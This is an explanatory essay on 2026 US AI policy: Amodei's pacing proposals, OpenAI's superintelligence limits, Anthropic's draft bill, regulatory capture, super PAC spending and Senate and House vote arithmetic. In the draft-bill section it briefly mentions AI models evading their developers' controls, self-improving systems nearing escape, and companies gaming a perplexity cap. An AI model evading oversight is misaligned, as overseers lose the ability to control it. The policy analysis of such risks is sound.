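A company gets one point more by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by slowing down. Suppose a law imposes a two-point penalty on any company that races. The bottom row becomes 2 and 0, and slowing down is the better choice whatever the rival does. This is the simplest case for a binding rule. The rule works only if the penalty is larger than the gain from racing and the law applies to the rival. An American law does not apply to a Chinese rival.

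Companies also can't easily solve the problem among themselves, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit output. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful kinds of co-ordination would be "legally challenging" without government support.

### Amodei's two plans

In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay he published four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he argued that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He thought that current models were very informative, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three steps:

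- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Amodei wanted governments to require the other companies to take it too. He said pacing did not mean halting training. *AI*, a newsletter post (Parekh, 2026), reports that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with him within hours, while Jensen Huang dissented. Huang's company sells chips to the others, so it had a commercial reason to object.

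*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into an outline for a federal law that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. As Parekh describes it, these companies would have to assess a model's risks every time they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed private firms would test models and could block internal training as well as releases. Evaluators would work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks. Companies could not train or deploy models past certain levels of ability without matching gains in safety and security.

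The remaining rule, aimed at self-improvement, would make a company wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. If a company finished such a model every four months, a 60-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about half the time before its successor arrived, and a 90-day wait for about three-quarters. Research would slow by less than that, because the previous model could still help. But no other company proposal deals so directly with the process Evan Hubinger fears most.

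Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which on the same assumption would cover about 12% of the time. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called the wait an experiment that might grow longer. He also postponed the first stage of training Anthropic's next model from November until at least January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work. These steps are a real sacrifice, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the wait and can end it whenever it likes.

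According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei still rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable" and wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. His outline is therefore close to the outline of the SAFE AI Act that its sponsors had published 11 days earlier, and it is stricter than anything that reached the Senate floor in 2026.

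### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Brockman instead proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to make the same commitment.

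OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports. He proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words, take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = (1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

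A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. A model that gives each correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8 and predicts better. Companies can calculate perplexity with little compute and use it to compare models, provided they use the same text.

The measure would have serious weaknesses as a legal limit. A company can make a model much more useful, and more dangerous, through later training or better tools without making it better at predicting ordinary text. It could also deliberately make a model slightly worse at predicting text to stay within the limit. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He nonetheless published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate.

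The larger gap is in enforcement. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They said only that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. As published, their proposal is an offer to negotiate a voluntary commitment, and a senator who wanted to turn it into a bill would have to add most of the provisions.

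### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

In June 2026 Amodei called for "more serious and binding regulation of AI" and said that the release of unsafe models "should be blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 16 October Politico reported on a confidential draft bill it had obtained, which Anthropic's representatives had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026) summarises the terms.

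Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would check the companies. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

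Most of the draft resembles the FRONTIER Act, and a spokesperson said it reflected proposals that Anthropic had advocated openly since June. But it differs from the June proposals in two ways. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* named four catastrophic risks, and the fourth was automated research, in which AI systems improve AI. The draft doesn't include that risk among its grounds for blocking a model, so to block a self-improving system, officials would have had to argue that it was already close to escaping. Anthropic (2026) also wrote in its June framework that courts should read any preemption narrowly, but the draft would have overridden more state law than Amodei was later willing to defend.

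凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese-language report, reprints a 7 December statement in which Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei conceded that the preemption clause was too broad and that the company should not have presented the document as a finished bill. He denied that Anthropic had retreated from strict regulation, and promised that it would support state and federal bills that fit his five principles or try to amend them.

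He explains the company's record by saying that it asked for the strictest rules it thought politicians would accept. That is a normal way to lobby, and in October, with Republicans in charge of both chambers, it may have been the right judgement. But when the company most worried about AI offers a modest bill, a legislator who wants a stronger one can't argue that even the industry supports it. Anthropic ended up with critics on both sides. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes mounting criticism from AI safety campaigners who had once been its closest allies. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026), published in the conservative magazine National Review, reports that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

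### Whether the rules would protect the largest companies

David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, often so that established companies can keep out new ones. People who want more regulation than Sacks does also make this charge. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares, and he objects to letting the industry police itself, an objection that would hold even if Amodei were completely sincere.

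If audits, reports and evaluators cost every company $25 million a year, that would be 0.05% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, 5% for one that takes in $500 million, and more than the entire revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. Rules with fixed costs like these favour large companies, and Sacks's charge would be right if they applied to everyone.

Most of the proposals apply only to some companies. Bills that start at $500 million in revenue exempt start-ups, although Lawfare, a legal publication, reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions spare them the cost of complying. They may have a point, since a large customer or investor can demand the same paperwork from a small supplier. A company that grows just past the threshold would also face all the compliance costs at once. The FRONTIER Act softens this by adding duties in tiers, with the most expensive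 reserved for companies above $5 billion. Amodei's plan would cover any company near the frontier, which could include a well-funded newcomer with a powerful model and hardly any revenue. That is sensible for safety, because the model is just as dangerous whoever owns it, but it also gives the newcomer the best reason to complain.

Speed limits have the opposite effect. If a leading company spends $20 billion a year on computing and a compulsory wait wastes 5% of it, the wait costs $1 billion, or 40 times as much as the audits in the example. Under Anthropic's version, only a model that advances the frontier has to wait, so competitors could keep catching up while the leader waited. A market leader would therefore be unlikely to propose such a rule to protect its lead.

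Companies could still capture regulators in a subtler way. If the law lets a company train a stronger model only once its safety work has kept pace, someone must decide what counts as good safety work. Anthropic has a large safety staff and would benefit if regulators copied its methods. The government can avoid this by writing the standards itself, as the SAFE AI Act's sponsors propose, instead of adopting a company's.

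Investors seemed untroubled by the November plan. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei announced the delay and asked for a speed limit, Parekh reports. Sacks could read this as shareholders expecting the rules to help the company. But one morning's rise is weak evidence for that, because investors may also have thought that Congress would never pass the rules, or been relieved that a security failure had not caused the delay.

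Campaign spending is better evidence, because it shows what people in the industry will pay for. If strict rules protected the largest companies, one would expect their executives and investors to fund candidates who supported those rules. Anthropic did, but the largest AI campaign group backed candidates who opposed them.

### The super PACs

Two networks of super PACs dominated AI-related campaign spending in 2026. A super PAC is a campaign group that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not co-ordinate with candidates.

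Leading the Future began in August 2025. Its early backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and Brockman, who gave in a personal capacity. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the aim of such groups as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The rival network, Public First (unrelated to the polling company of the same name), supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set it up, and Anthropic gave $20 million to its parent organisation in February 2026.

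Brockman helped pay for a campaign against state regulation in the same year that he asked for limits on superintelligence. The two positions are compatible if he wants one national or global rule and no state ones. But a legislator in Albany or Sacramento who had proposed a safety bill would have encountered the campaign he helped fund long before his essay.

Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed Federal Election Commission records for The Intercept. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million, or 42%, went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act. Bores was running for Congress in Manhattan and lost June's Democratic primary to Micah Lasher. He argued afterwards that the money had helped to "elevate the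 issue of AI". That may be true, but other state legislators will have noticed his defeat.

The networks were more cautious in the general election. By 26 October Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on it and had $34 million left. Only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to closely contested general election races. Sledge also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which makes the money harder to trace. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's questions.

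According to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, AI super PACs made their largest general election bet on a race in South Carolina, and their candidate lost. Most of the Republicans they backed also lost. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million and finds that most of their spending in competitive races backed losing candidates.

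They could still claim an impressive record because they backed many candidates who were certain to win. A group that supports 40 candidates in safe seats and ten in close races, and loses eight of the close ones, has still won 84% of its races (42 ÷ 50). Backing safe candidates may also help a group gain access to members who would have won without its support. Unspent money can influence Congress too. A member deciding whether to sponsor an AI bill in 2027 knows how much Leading the Future was prepared to spend against Bores, and that it had $34 million left in late October.

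### What the election results say about AI

Democrats won both chambers by wide margins on 3 November. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", Stan reports. Public First had spent money on the outcome, so it was not a neutral observer. A simpler explanation for most of the industry's losses is that voters turned against the President's party, and Republicans in close races tended to lose regardless of who paid for their advertisements.

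The law firm WilmerHale found in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* that AI had become a newly prominent subject. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. Any of these issues can make a politician less friendly towards AI companies, though none of them concerns human extinction.

Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. That fits the polls, in which few voters named AI among their top issues. It also judged that the industry's groups had done poorly, that pro-safety groups had done well, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. These findings are consistent, because an election about prices and a war can still put supporters of AI regulation in charge of committees.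 But the new majority would be unwise to assume that voters elected it to regulate superintelligence.

From January, Democrats will choose which bills get a markup and a vote in both chambers. Maria Cantwell, who thought Ted Cruz's approach too weak, is in line to take over his committee. Chairs can also issue subpoenas without sixty votes or the President's signature. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and to be the subject of hearings and subpoenas.

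### Votes in the Congress that sits from January 2027

John Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats, which would leave them four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate and 11 short of the number needed to override a veto. An override also takes 290 votes in the House if all 435 members vote.

House Democrats can pass a bill by themselves, but the number of Republicans they need to override a veto depends on the size of their majority. The table shows that number for three possible majorities if every Democrat supports the bill.

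| | Republicans needed to pass a bill | Republicans needed to override a veto | Share of the chamber's Republicans needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, 56 Democrats | 4 | 11 | 25% |
| House, 230 Democrats | 0 | 60 | 29% |
| House, 240 Democrats | 0 | 50 | 26% |
| House, 250 Democrats | 0 | 40 | 22% |

Each Democrat who votes no adds one to every figure in the Senate row and to the House override figures. A bill strict enough to please Bernie Sanders would probably lose the votes of several of his more cautious colleagues.

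It is easy to imagine four Republican senators supporting an AI safety law. Josh Hawley has co-written a bill on compulsory testing, Katie Britt and James Lankford have co-written one on disclosure, and John Kennedy wants a kill switch, though he wanted companies to control it. But they have supported different bills, all milder than licensing. All four might vote for a law on testing and disclosure, and yet none of them might vote for the MONITOR Act.

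An override would need the votes of about a quarter of the Republicans in each chamber. Congress overrode Trump once in his first term, after he vetoed the annual defence act in December 2020. The House voted 322 to 87 and the Senate 81 to 13. Both parties regard that act as essential, and Trump had only weeks left in office. A stand-alone AI bill in 2027 would have neither advantage. Its sponsors could try to add their rules to the defence act, so that Trump could block them only by vetoing the military's budget plans. But they would first need sixty senators willing to pass the act with those rules included.
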